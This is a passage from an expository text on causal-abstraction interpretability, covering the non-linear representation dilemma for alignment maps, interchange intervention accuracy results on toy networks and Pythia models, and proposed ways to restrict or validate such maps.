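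This map would not be admissible if h1 and h2 were the original coordinates, because a and b each depend on both. Buchholz and colleagues exclude maps that combine and split variables at once because they find them hard to interpret causally. This exclusion prevents trivial results, but it also rules out the rotations that DAS uses. To represent these rotations, we have to rotate the axes before building the causal space, and the axioms do not distinguish a rotation from a lookup table. SCM abstraction has the same problem, because its definitions don't require linearity either.

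### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the map may be any one-to-one function on each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can show. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as is true of text.
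- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation in every layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets a map recover any of the algorithm's variables from the activation, and the third ensures that the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The original XOR network violates the second assumption because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption at initialisation.

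Sutter and colleagues also trained some of these maps, because a proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find one. In their first task, a three-layer network learned to decide whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They tested the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. With linear maps, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the information is no longer there in usable form. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

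The second task was a version of the name-completion task, run on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after full training. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step from the start.

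A randomly initialised model cannot be running an algorithm for a task it is unable to perform, so the map must have learned the task, using the model as a fixed final stage. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of whether to restrict the map a dilemma. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. Without a restriction, a high IIA may carry no information about the network.

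### Ways of restricting the map

The most common response is to keep the linear restriction. Grant and colleagues mention the theorem but consider only linear maps in their study of DAS. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support, because the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. But they say they can't formally justify the intuition behind the restriction, and the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that these maps can also learn part of a task.

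Another approach is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's IIA on the new names was low. In their other experiments, the maps generalised to unseen examples, so test data from the same distribution is not enough to detect an overly powerful map.

Feucht and colleagues provide a more demanding test of this kind. They used DAS to find separate linear subspaces for addition and for months, then patched between the two tasks. Copying the relevant activation from "6+8=" into a question about months should make Llama answer "February", and such patches succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that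 were exactly 100 too high. Patching also recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases where the model had answered the month question wrongly. Neither subspace was trained on patches between tasks, so a map that had only memorised the answers to one task would not easily explain these results.

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing the internal representations of many variants of each. They don't align a network with a stated algorithm, because they regard successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. To test their method, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, and made 100 transformers for each. Similarity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. The method still depends on linearity,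 because it measures how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into the other's.

Even a linear map that passes these tests may not correspond to the mechanism the network normally uses. Liu and Chen showed this for DAS using planted pathways.
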